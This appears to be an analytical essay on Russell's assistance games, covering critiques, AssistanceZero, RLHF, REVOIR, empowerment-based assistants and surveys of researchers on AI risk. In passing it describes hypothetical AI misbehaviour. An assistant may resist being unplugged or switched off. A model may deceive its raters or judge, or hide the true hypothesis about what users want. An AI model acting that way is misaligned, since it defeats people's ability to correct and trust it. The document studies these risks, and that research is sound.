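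An invented example shows how such a tiny error can matter. A machine assumes that a person values a reward a year away at 95 per cent of the same reward today, but the true figure is 94 per cent. The machine is considering a reward function that gives her 950 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 when she leaves a year later. It calculates that the visit is worth 950 − 950 = 0, so it expects her to behave the same way whether or not her reward function includes these points. It could include them by mistake and never detect the mistake. At her real discount rate, the visit is worth 950 − 940 = 10, which would outweigh any real preference worth a point or two. A smaller error in the discount rate would do the same damage if the points were larger.

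Some errors are less dangerous. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate showed that a machine can be completely wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still learn the right ranking, as long as the noise has the form it assumes. Milli and colleagues found a similar result for their maximum likelihood robot. Mistakes about which options a person had are more serious. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman, Shah and Dragan which found that these can be catastrophic. For instance, a machine that doesn't know the trains are on strike may conclude that a commuter prefers the bus.

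Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a small error about discounting had a small effect. Both results are correct, and they differ mainly in which reward functions the machine considers. In the experiments with grids and spacecraft, the machine was given everything about the reward except one number, so it couldn't conclude that a room was worth 950 points. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and look for the worst case, without estimating how often it would arise. They suggest that designers might avoid the problem by ruling out the reward functions that cause it, but the designers must then be sure they haven't ruled out the true one.

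This creates a difficulty for Russell's broad prior. A prior that includes more reward functions is less likely to exclude the true one, but it also includes more that the machine can't tell apart if it is slightly wrong about how people choose. A designer can make the strange ones improbable without excluding them, and Russell could reasonably say that a good prior does this. But when the machine expects the same behaviour under two reward functions, observing people's behaviour can't correct their relative probabilities. A broad prior is a good way to avoid leaving out the true reward function, but the machine also needs a fairly accurate account of human choice.

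Russell's claim that an error of 0.1 per cent would still leave people far better off is less convincing. He measures the error by what people end up with, which designers can't set directly. They can only try to make the model of people more accurate, and a model that is 99.9 per cent accurate may not lead to 99.9 per cent of the utility. Even the encouraging theorem limits only the error in θ. Hong and colleagues explain that they can't limit the resulting loss in performance without knowing where the machine will operate, because some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one.

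The reply from cognitive science holds up better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which brings together several of Skalse's papers, describes two ways to improve a model of people: adding what psychologists know about human behaviour by hand, or trying to learn the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an obstacle mainly to the second, and Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others found it difficult to learn people's biases from demonstrations without prior knowledge. The theorem doesn't prevent psychologists from building in their own judgements about what counts as a mistake. Better models of people should make assistants more reliable, as they did in the experiments. But nobody can yet say how good a model has to be before a machine can safely act on it against a person's orders.

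## Is the framework a solution or a statement of the problem?

However good their models of people become, the designers of an assistance game still have to choose the rule that turns behaviour into beliefs about what people want. Alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2022 that choosing this rule is the whole problem. He called Russell's proposal the most publicly prominent alignment agenda, but said it almost entirely fails to address the core problems he expects on the way to advanced AI. In his view, specifying a rule that converges on a desirable goal is "just a reframing" of specifying the goal, and the uncertainty is a red herring. He called this a "wrong-way reduction" and removed the assistance game from the introductory AI safety course he had designed.

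### Which way the reduction goes

In mathematics, one problem reduces to another if the second is easier and solving it leaves little of the first to solve. David Chapman's *Wrong-way reductions*, a web page on Meaningness, gives the example of someone who wants to get from rural California to Athens, Georgia. A flight from San Francisco to Atlanta covers most of the journey and leaves only the trips to and from the airports. A wrong-way reduction replaces a problem with a harder one. An example is predicting which team will win a match by predicting how many goals each will score and comparing the two numbers. Predicting exact scores is harder than predicting the winner, even though comparing them is easy.

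Chapman observes that people who reason this way tend to pay too little attention to an "if" in their argument. One example is the theory that people should do whatever God commands. If they knew what God wanted, they would know how to act, but finding that out is harder than answering the original question. Russell's proposal also depends on an "if". A machine could determine what to pursue if it had a rule for reliably finding human preferences, but nobody has written such a rule.

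Ngo's two descriptions of the mistake are not equivalent, since a reframing leaves a problem as hard as it was and a wrong-way reduction makes it harder. For some tasks, neither description fits. In the Minecraft game, the player's house plan is one of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, so identifying it could take about 1,330 yes-or-no answers. Laidlaw and colleagues did not have to write down any player's plan, because one learning procedure works for all of them, so here the reduction makes the problem easier. But Ngo's criticism is about learning everything that people care about, which is a much larger target.

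### The square root

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Scott Alexander similarly complained that the framework kicks the can up a level. Designers wanted to avoid having to hard-code human preferences correctly the first time, but he wrote that they now have to do the same with the rules for working out those preferences.

Russell replied that Alexander's argument misses the point. Suppose someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head. If you instead write down a square-root algorithm and prove it correct, you have also moved the problem up a level, but you have made a great deal of progress. By Alexander's argument, he said, all of computer science would count as no progress.

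Yudkowsky conceded that learning preferences, rather than hard-coding them, is progress towards a machine so well aligned that nobody would need to stop it. He also agreed that a rule for correctly learning all human preferences could almost certainly be written as a much shorter program than the preferences themselves. But he denied that anyone knows such a rule, or that it must be short enough to write in twenty lines of code. He expected any rule stated in English to be either too vague to mean anything or fatal in a way he could demonstrate.

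If Yudkowsky is right about simplicity, the label "wrong-way reduction" is too harsh, at least when difficulty is measured by how much designers have to write. But a short rule can still be very hard to find, just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess.

Russell's analogy is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can check a proposed square root by squaring it, without knowing the root beforehand. One ancient method for finding the root of a number *N* takes a guess *x*, replaces it with the average of *x* and *N*/*x*, and repeats. For *N* = 10 and a first guess of 3, this gives 3.1667 and then 3.16228, whose square is 10.00002. The error after each step equals the square of the previous error divided by twice the previous guess, so once a guess is above the root, every further step more than halves the error. This proves that the method works, and the proof is possible because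 everyone agrees that the square root of *N* is the positive number *x* for which *x*² = *N*.

Human preferences have no agreed equation like this. Alexander considers several ways to define his own. His brain's reward centre would probably be most active on a lot of heroin. His behaviour on the day he wrote the essay suggests that he likes to write and delete articles while cursing at the keyboard. On his worst days he has wished that the world didn't exist. A designer could also aim for what his best self would want. A machine that perfectly satisfied one of these definitions would fail by the others.

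Dylan Hadfield-Menell ran into the same difficulty when he was asked on the AXRP podcast how realistic it is that a person knows θ, the quantity that stands for what she wants. He gave two readings of θ, and neither satisfies all the assumptions of the game. If θ represents her welfare, as a moral philosopher might define it, it could stay fixed, as the game requires, but its connection to her behaviour might be extremely complicated, and she might not know it. If θ represents how she feels from day to day, her behaviour would be a better guide to it, but it would not stay fixed.

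A machine also cannot discover the right definition just by observing more. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (Perry, 2019), Hadfield-Menell contrasted errors about objectives with errors about physics. A machine that starts with the wrong physics can push things, see what happens and correct itself. What the machine is *supposed* to do is arbitrary by comparison, so the designer has to get it right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem has the same consequence, since a machine can infer preferences from behaviour only if it already has some normative assumptions.

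A researcher using Russell's framework can still prove that an algorithm computes the correct posterior, given a prior and a model of how people choose. In the analogy, this is a proof that a program solves *x*² = *N*, when people dispute whether *x*² = *N* is the right equation. The proof is useful, but it covers the part of the problem that critics were least worried about.

Programmers often manage without a complete specification, and Russell could reasonably say that designers can too. They can test a learning rule on cases where everyone agrees, such as whether a babysitting robot should take children to a burning park, and reject any rule that fails. This would eliminate many bad rules, but two rules can give the same result in every such case and still give different results on how to reshape a society, where there is no answer to check them against.

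Ngo is therefore right about where the difficulty lies. "Red herring" goes a little too far, because uncertainty makes the machine ask questions while it is learning. But a good learning rule would already make the machine uncertain whenever it should be, and a machine with a bad rule can still reach the wrong conclusion however uncertain it is.

### A formal definition

Several people who know the assistance game well, including the original paper's lead author, describe it as a statement of the problem. The discussion so far has treated it as a proposed solution.

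The paper supports both readings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the game in their abstract as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". They also warn that computing the best joint plan for the person and the machine is not the same as "solving" the game. But their closing recommendation, that designers build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", sounds much more like a solution.

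Hadfield-Menell told Perry he had found it incredibly difficult to convey what the paper was for. He had come to see it as a new definition of success. AI researchers usually ask whether a machine is good at achieving its goal, but he wanted them to ask whether a person and a machine together are good at achieving the person's goal. The game is a simpler, related problem on which researchers can make progress. He did not claim that it describes the real world, but he hopes the progress will carry over.

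In 2021 he told AXRP more explicitly that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. They can suggest what a safe interaction with an advanced system would look like, but they don't show how to build one. He said that using current technology to design a system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems capable enough to be a threat. For long-term risk, he thought the games were mainly useful at that point for showing which research to invest in, such as better estimates of uncertainty about what people want.

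Rohin Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". Yudkowsky had earlier proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Shah calls this English poetry about the same thing. Neither idea explains how to build a machine that does what we want. Paul Christiano suggests that critics might do better to call the assistance game a restatement of the problem, and perhaps a reasonable way to explain it to AI researchers without talking about killer robots. On that view, one should compare it with other statements of the problem, not with methods for solving it.

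By that standard, the assistance game has an obvious advantage over coherent extrapolated volition because one can calculate with it. Its disadvantage is that it is precise about everything except θ, which stands for the human's preferences without specifying which preferences should count. Extrapolated volition is vague, but it at least points to the preferences people would have after reflection.

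### What a precise statement is good for

A precise statement of the problem lets researchers compare proposals that otherwise look unrelated. Hadfield-Menell told Perry that he thinks of each proposal as a pair of strategies, one for how people convey what they want and one for how the machine responds. In the debate proposal, for example, AI systems argue and a person judges who won. The person's strategy is how she judges, and researchers can ask how much harm her mistakes would do.

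On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell applied this to a person who teaches a robot by moving around a maze. She can head for the squares she likes while the robot assumes that she is roughly doing what she wants. This conveys a limited amount, but a few mistakes should leave the robot only somewhat wrong about her preferences. Alternatively, they can agree on a code in which moves left and right stand for zeros and ones, which lets her convey her preferences in as much detail as she likes. But if the robot has the code slightly wrong, it might do the opposite of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell said that the code turns a "preference specification problem" into a "preference specification specification problem", and that it isn't clear anyone is better off. This is close to Ngo's complaint, but Hadfield-Menell was criticizing one way of playing the game, and he used the game to find the problem.

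*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) uses the framework to compare two ways of learning from people. In reward learning, the machine first collects feedback, then estimates the reward and acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single policy both learns and acts, switching between the two as needed. A robot that has to bake a pie, but doesn't know which filling its owner likes, can make the pastry while she is out and ask her when she gets back. It can also put off a question until the answer matters. The paper shows that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem in which all communication has to happen before the machine acts. Its case for dropping that restriction is convincing, but the assistants it describes still need a prior and a model of the person.

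A formal model can also expose a choice that designers hadn't noticed they were making. In an AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that encounters lava after its designers tested it on dirt paths and grass. Since the tests included no lava, the robot should be unsure what its designers think of lava. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely. Both give 8 for a detour, but a path through the lava is worth 30 under one and −10 under the other. The lava path averages 10, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. A more cautious robot compares the worst cases, −10 and 8, and takes the detour.

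Cautious planning of this kind failed completely when he first tried it. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what a person would do, so the right number can't be inferred from behaviour, and his algorithm picked one arbitrarily. If the algorithm adds 50 to the second reward function in the example, the lava is worth 30 or 40 and the detour 8 or 58. The worst cases are now 30 for the lava and 8 for the detour, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. To fix this, the designer has to choose an outcome that every reward function scores the same, because the robot's uncertainty doesn't determine one. That choice determines what the robot falls back on when it is very unsure. As he put it, the designer has to tell the robot what to do when it doesn't know what to do.

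The statement also leaves partial alignment undefined. Hadfield-Menell told Perry that he didn't know what the term means for a machine of limited ability. His example was a chess program whose goal is for its owner to win, but which looks only three moves ahead and then judges positions by a rough formula. If somebody chose the formula to make it lose, the program would still have the right goal and would still play a winning move whenever it found one within three moves. He could write down many mathematical properties of such a program but didn't know which to call partial alignment. This is a large gap because every real machine will have limited abilities.

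### How tractable does each reading make the problem?

Some of the optimism about assistance games depends on treating them as a solution. Researchers have found an efficient algorithm for computing the best joint plan, and a participant in one online discussion took such results as a sign that the approach might soon apply to real-world problems. But someone still has to supply the prior and the model of the person that the algorithm starts from.

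Russell's guarantee in Science Focus, that machines which solve the formal problem will be beneficial, also means different things depending on how the framework is read. If the framework is a solution, the guarantee suggests that the remaining work is mostly computation. If the formal problem is a statement of what people need from machines, the guarantee is true almost by definition, since researchers would reject any formal problem whose solution turned out to harm people. In that case, it gives no indication of how hard the problem is.

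Other grounds for optimism remain, and none requires anyone to have the learning rule already. Learning what someone wants is often easier than writing it down, and designers can already benefit from this in tasks where people can check the result, such as building a house in Minecraft. Yudkowsky's concession means that the rule designers need for the general case is probably much simpler than human values. Researchers can also use the games to find flaws in a proposal before anyone builds it.

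Shah and Ngo disagreed about how much a statement of the problem is worth. Shah compared the assistance game to the rocket equation. He said that someone who wanted to go to the Moon should be excited to discover that equation, even with 99 per cent of the problem still ahead. Ngo answered that the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of reaching the Moon, whereas the assistance game accounts for less than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of alignment, and probably less than 1 per cent. Shah didn't know how Ngo was separating conceptual work from the rest, and the percentages are only impressions.

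The comparison supports Ngo's view. The rocket equation relates the speed a rocket gains to the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is fuel. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second and the rocket has to gain 9, it must weigh about 20 times (*e*³) as much at launch as when it is empty, so 95 per cent of its launch mass has to be fuel. An engineer can measure these quantities before the flight and find out whether the design is good enough. A designer can learn from the assistance game what is needed, but not how accurate a model of people has to be, and nobody can measure θ to check.

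Shah thought researchers who seriously tried to make assistance games work had about a 50 per cent chance of concluding that the learning rule had basically doomed them. If that were the only objection, he thought it would still be blindingly obvious that they should try.

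## Can this kind of uncertainty be built into systems trained by deep learning?

Shah thinks assistance games are a pretty great framework, but he doesn't work on them, mainly because he doesn't see how they would work as a solution if very capable AI comes from scaled-up deep learning. He would be excited to develop the framework further if such AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms instead.

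### Why training doesn't settle how a system reasons

A program that solves an assistance game contains a set of possible reward functions, a probability for each, and a rule for updating the probabilities when the person acts. An engineer wrote all three parts and can inspect or change them. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives a typical example of inverse reinforcement learning with the same structure, in which engineers wrote a model of helicopter flight with a few unknown numbers and an algorithm worked out those numbers by observing a skilled pilot.

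In deep learning, engineers choose a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a loss function, which scores its outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score. Shah describes this as a search over programs for one that performs well. Engineers don't write the program that the search finds, which is the intelligent part of the system. For Russell's safety argument to apply, that program would have to maintain uncertainty about what people want and reduce it by observing them.

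Training can't ensure that a system has this kind of uncertainty, because it constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Suppose engineers train a household robot to stop whenever its owner says "stop". One program might treat the word as evidence of what she wants, another might halt at the sound of it, and a third might aim for a high score and stop because carrying on would lose it points. All three score perfectly. If the owner then silently reaches for the plug, the first program has a reason to let her, but the second has no response to plugs, and the third lets her only if it expects to lose points otherwise. The engineers could add plugs to the training, but many different programs would pass that test too. Shah adds that people who try to solve this problem rediscover many of the directions that other alignment researchers already work on.

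The difficulty extends beyond human preferences. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that should maximise staples if snow is purple and paperclips otherwise. It would start out uncertain which to make, observe that snow is white, and make paperclips from then on. He says nobody knows how to give an AI even this goal.

### The AlphaZero exchange

Russell thought this was true only of systems based purely on deep learning. Future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, either because the combination works better or because designers choose it for safety. His example was AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a hand-written search algorithm uses both to look ahead. Russell called such systems "old-fashioned search-tree players". The search is an obvious place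 to put uncertainty about the goal, because it can average over several reward functions.

Yudkowsky replied "Fair enough" and agreed that engineers can train some powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, as long as they face situations like those in training. He then raised two difficulties, one of which is that nobody knows whether this good behaviour would continue as the method scales up to general intelligence, including AIs that build other AIs.

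The other difficulty is that programmers have to define the goal over the system's sensor readings, or over an environment that they fully understand. They can write a loss function that rewards certain webcam images, but they don't know how to direct the system at the paperclips in front of the webcam. A system trained on the images could score just as well by showing the webcam a picture of paperclips. Yudkowsky allowed that human judges might help if nothing could fool or harm them and the system could learn from few enough examples.

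Russell was right that a hybrid system can play an assistance game. His colleagues later built one, but in an environment they understood completely.

### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues extended AlphaZero to their Minecraft game, in which an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

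They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. An assistant trained with it built houses easily when it could see the plan, but built almost nothing when the plan was hidden. The scoring helps to explain this. Placing a block that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average, so it raises the expected score only when *p* is above one half. Early in training, most guesses are less likely than that to be right, so the assistant learns not to place blocks. With careful tuning, it built about 7 per cent of the house. Part of the tuning was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might prevent the player from acting so that it could do the work itself.

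Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the plan from deciding what to do. Its network proposes actions, estimates future reward, predicts the player's next action, and gives a probability for each type of block at each position. During training, the algorithm compares these probabilities with the real plans. A search like AlphaZero's then simulates actions and the player's responses, and averages the reward over the possible plans.

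The assistant doesn't have to list all of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The score is a sum over blocks, so the expected value of placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that position, and the whole grid needs 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers. Human preferences may not separate into independent parts like this, because how much people value one thing often depends on what else they have.

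To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues also needed a model of the player. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared several models. Models that assumed nearly optimal play completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, whereas people completed 25 per cent. Models that imitated people predicted single actions well but fell behind over a whole session. The best model combined imitation with planning. Assistants trained with it generally worked best, while those trained with the nearly optimal models were the worst.

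Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained with methods common for language models. One learned to predict the player's actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate a human assistant. The table shows average results with the simulated player. In every row, the player and any assistant together completed about 90 per cent of the house.

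| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. After a practice round, each built the same house four times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with an expert human. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

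This is good evidence that a large assistance game can be tractable and that the resulting assistant can help real people, but weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current training methods. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human assistant, while AssistanceZero trained in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with full training from human feedback, because people would have had to judge single actions, such as whether a step left was better than a step up.

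Another test bears on Shah's objection. When the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. They conclude that its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play. The result also means that a learned program was enough to produce the helpful behaviour. The network still outputs probabilities for the plan, but the test doesn't show that its choice of action depends on them.

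### How training from human feedback differs

Developers train most of today's AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. The assistant is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

These methods, like assistance games, use human behaviour as evidence about a reward function that nobody writes by hand. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes them as special cases of the assistance game in which the person acts only to give information about the reward.

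The differences matter more for Russell's argument. The reward model usually gives each response a single score, without a range of possible values, and engineers usually stop updating the model before they release the assistant. The system therefore has no explicit posterior over reward functions that a user's objection could update. The people who gave the feedback are also usually not the assistant's users.

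RLHF can also discourage an assistant from asking clarifying questions. Suppose a request has two meanings, and 60 per cent of users intend the first. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking which meaning the user intends lowers the score by 0.1. An assistant that guesses the first meaning averages 0.6, and one that asks before answering gets 0.9. But a rater who sees only the next message doesn't see the better answer that the question leads to. If raters give the question 0.3 on average, training favours guessing. Laidlaw and colleagues make this criticism of systems that train on single responses. The problem is less serious where developers train on whole conversations.

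A participant in an online discussion argued that ChatGPT can still learn a user's preferences during a conversation, even though its training has ended. This is a fair reply to the claim that such systems can't adapt, and the adaptation can look much like the updating in an assistance game. But training selected this behaviour because it scored well, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the system treats an objection as evidence about its goal or has only learned to go along with objections.

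Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF rewards an assistant for fooling its raters, whereas an assistance game rewards it according to what the person really wants. They outline how to train a language model this way but leave it for future work. Task descriptions would replace the house plans, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and would gain nothing by deceiving the simulated user. It could still gain by deceiving the judge, though they expect this to be harder because the judge would be as capable as the assistant and would have the task description.

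### Giving language models explicit beliefs

Another approach is to keep the probabilities outside the network. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REVOIR, which treats a conversation as an assistance game. A language model proposes several hypotheses, in ordinary sentences, about what the user means, and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks only when the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user, as it would in the example with two meanings.

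REVOIR was tested on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone who hasn't said they prefer non-dairy milk. When it could see examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

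In a second test, on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a bad answer afterwards. None of the other methods adapted like this. Reasoning at length before answering didn't reliably make up for a model's lack of explicit beliefs. With its reasoning effort increased, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

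REVOIR shows that designers can add this kind of uncertainty to a language model without retraining it. It can also propose new hypotheses as the conversation continues, which Bayes' rule alone doesn't do. But a language model assigns each hypothesis its weight, and nothing guarantees that hypotheses weighted at 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose this method partly because they doubted that designers would have a trustworthy prior or reliable estimates of how likely a user is to say a given thing. Their users were also language models. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead.

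Simpler methods rely even more on the model's own account of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to rate how incomplete a request is, from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. The rating is part of the agent's output, so producing it is another learned behaviour, and it may not match any uncertainty that guides the agent's other choices.

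### Helping without inferring a reward

Some researchers at Berkeley, including Anca Dragan, a co-author of the original assistance game paper, have tried to avoid inferring preferences. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase a person's *empowerment*, which measures how much her actions affect what happens next. Suppose she is in a room with four doors and tries one at random. If only one is unlocked, her choice carries about 0.81 bits of information about where she ends up. If all four are unlocked, it carries 2 bits. An assistant can therefore help by unlocking doors, without knowing where she wants to go.

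Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. One assumption is that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is unlikely for a real person. They tested the method with a simulated human partner in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91. An assistant that tried to infer the partner's reward scored 39, which was worse than the 69 scored by one that acted at random.

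Empowerment can also conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer holiday options. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them. Maximising empowerment is also a fixed objective, which Russell wanted to avoid. If switching off the assistant would leave a person with fewer options, the assistant has a reason to stay on.

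Ellis and colleagues adapted the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained it to suggest only text to which another model assigns a high probability, so that it handles routine code and leaves decisions to the programmer. Suppose the combined probability must be at least 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three have a combined probability of 0.86, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.51, so the training example stops after three.

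Eighteen people tried both this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, and 78 per cent said they preferred this one. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and deleted less of what they accepted. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, so part of its advantage was that it interrupted less. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, and predicting someone's next line of code is much easier than predicting when a decision about their life should be left to them.

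### Tractability at the scale of frontier models

The theory of assistance games has also advanced. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, gives the first provably efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds. This is difficult because the number of joint plans grows extremely quickly. With only ten possible preferences, and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are 5¹⁵ joint plans, or about 30 billion.

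Their methods eventually earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed joint plan would earn. They also prove that, under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game, though particular games may be easier. The guarantee has demanding conditions. The person must follow a learning algorithm too, and her preferences can't change in response to what the assistant does. The computing time is bounded by a polynomial in the number of possible preferences, which is efficient for a short list but offers no practical guarantee when there are 10⁴⁰⁰.

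The experiments also used systems much less capable than frontier models, the most capable available. AssistanceZero uses a small network built for one game, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, with an even smaller model for some tests to save computing power. A company with far more computing power could probably manage the computation, so the old complaint that assistance games work only in toy worlds is now weaker.

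Shah's objection remains, because more computing power doesn't determine what kind of program training produces. A developer could run REVOIR on a frontier model today, and the model would probably ask better questions. But it would still propose the hypotheses, simulate the user and judge the results. If the model had learned to favour something other than what people want, it could leave out the true hypothesis or give it a low weight, and the explicit probabilities would then make a bad decision look carefully reasoned.

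## Did the framing make AI risk more credible to machine learning researchers?

Most of the objections so far come from people who already thought advanced AI could be dangerous. Russell was also trying to persuade machine learning researchers, who build the systems. Many of them had given the danger little thought.

His framing could have made worry about AI risk respectable enough for machine learning researchers to discuss, because an assistance game has states, actions and payoffs, like many of the problems they already work on. But a researcher who heard about a proof might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, and one who noticed how much the proof assumed might have decided that people who worry about AI are naive.

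These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the formal problem made the danger respectable, more researchers should have considered it important and worth working on. If they thought Russell had a fix, more should have called the problem easy. If they found the worry naive, more should have said the problem was unimportant or not real. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed machine learning researchers on these points since 2016, using Russell's words.

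### The passage and the answers

In each survey, some researchers read an excerpt from an argument Russell published in 2014, which AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reproduces. Russell writes that the main concern is a machine's ability to make good decisions in pursuit of its objective, not "spooky emergent consciousness". He argues that this objective may not match human values, and that a capable enough machine will protect itself and acquire resources to achieve it.

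Russell also argues that if a machine's objective depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the others to extremes. He compares this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Suppose a machine runs a farm and its score is the size of the harvest. Each extra tonne of fertiliser adds a little to the harvest and kills some of the fish in the river. The machine keeps adding fertiliser until another tonne would add nothing to the harvest, because the fish don't count towards its score.

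The passage describes the danger but offers no remedy, so the answers show researchers' views of the problem but not of Russell's approach to it. The question also names Russell, so some of the agreement may be deference to a well-known textbook author.

After reading the passage, researchers said whether it points at an important problem. They also said how valuable it is to work on that problem today and how hard it is, compared with other problems in AI. The 2016 figures below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), and the later ones from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022).

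| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% |
| | Very important | 34% | 37% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% |
| How valuable is work on it today? | Much less valuable | 22% | 10% |
| | Less valuable | 41% | 30% |
| | As valuable as other problems | 28% | 33% |
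| | More valuable | 7% | 19% |
| | Much more valuable | 1.4% | 8% |
| How hard is it? | Much easier | 7% | 5% |
| | Easier | 19% | 9% |
| | As hard as other problems | 42% | 29% |
| | Harder | 23% | 31% |
| | Much harder | 10% | 26% |
| Responses to the whole survey | | 352 | 738 |
| Response rate | | 21% | 17% |

In 2016, 70 per cent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, though AI Impacts' own summary gives the figure as two thirds. The question made agreement easy, since three of the five possible answers begin with "yes". Only 5 per cent placed the problem among the most important in the field, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. Just 1.4 per cent, at most five people, thought it much more valuable.

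Researchers completed the survey in May and June 2016, the year the assistance game paper appeared and a year before Russell's TED talk. His remedy could not yet have been widely known, so a short, precise statement of the danger was enough to persuade most of them that there was a problem.

Scott Alexander, writing on his blog Slate Star Codex, described the passage as the standard argument for AI risk "framed in a very normal-sounding and non-threatening way". (He discloses that the survey's lead author was his girlfriend.) He was struck that so many researchers accepted the argument and so few thought it urgent. He suggested that they might see little point in working on the problem yet. He also wondered whether they agreed with each step but didn't act on the conclusion because it would be a lot of work and would make them look weird. If so, a respectable formal problem might make them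 more willing to act.

By 2022, the share of researchers who thought the problem was at least as valuable to work on as other problems had risen from 36 to 60 per cent. The share who thought it was harder or much harder than other problems had risen from 33 to 57 per cent, and the share who thought it was easier or much easier had fallen from 26 to 14 per cent. Fewer researchers dismissed it as unreal or unimportant.

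If Russell's framing had made alignment look easy or silly to the field as a whole, these numbers should have moved the other way. They fit the hopeful hypothesis better, especially because opinion about the value of working on the problem changed more than opinion about its importance. But they don't rule out a harmful effect, because some researchers may have heard Russell speak and become less concerned while other influences made the rest of the field more concerned.

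### How reliable are the answers?

Each percentage is based on fewer people than the table suggests, because AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents. If only 100 people answered Russell's questions in each year, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 14 points. The 24-point rises in value and difficulty are well outside that range. The 12-point rise in the share who called the problem at least moderately important is just within it, so with groups that small it could be chance.

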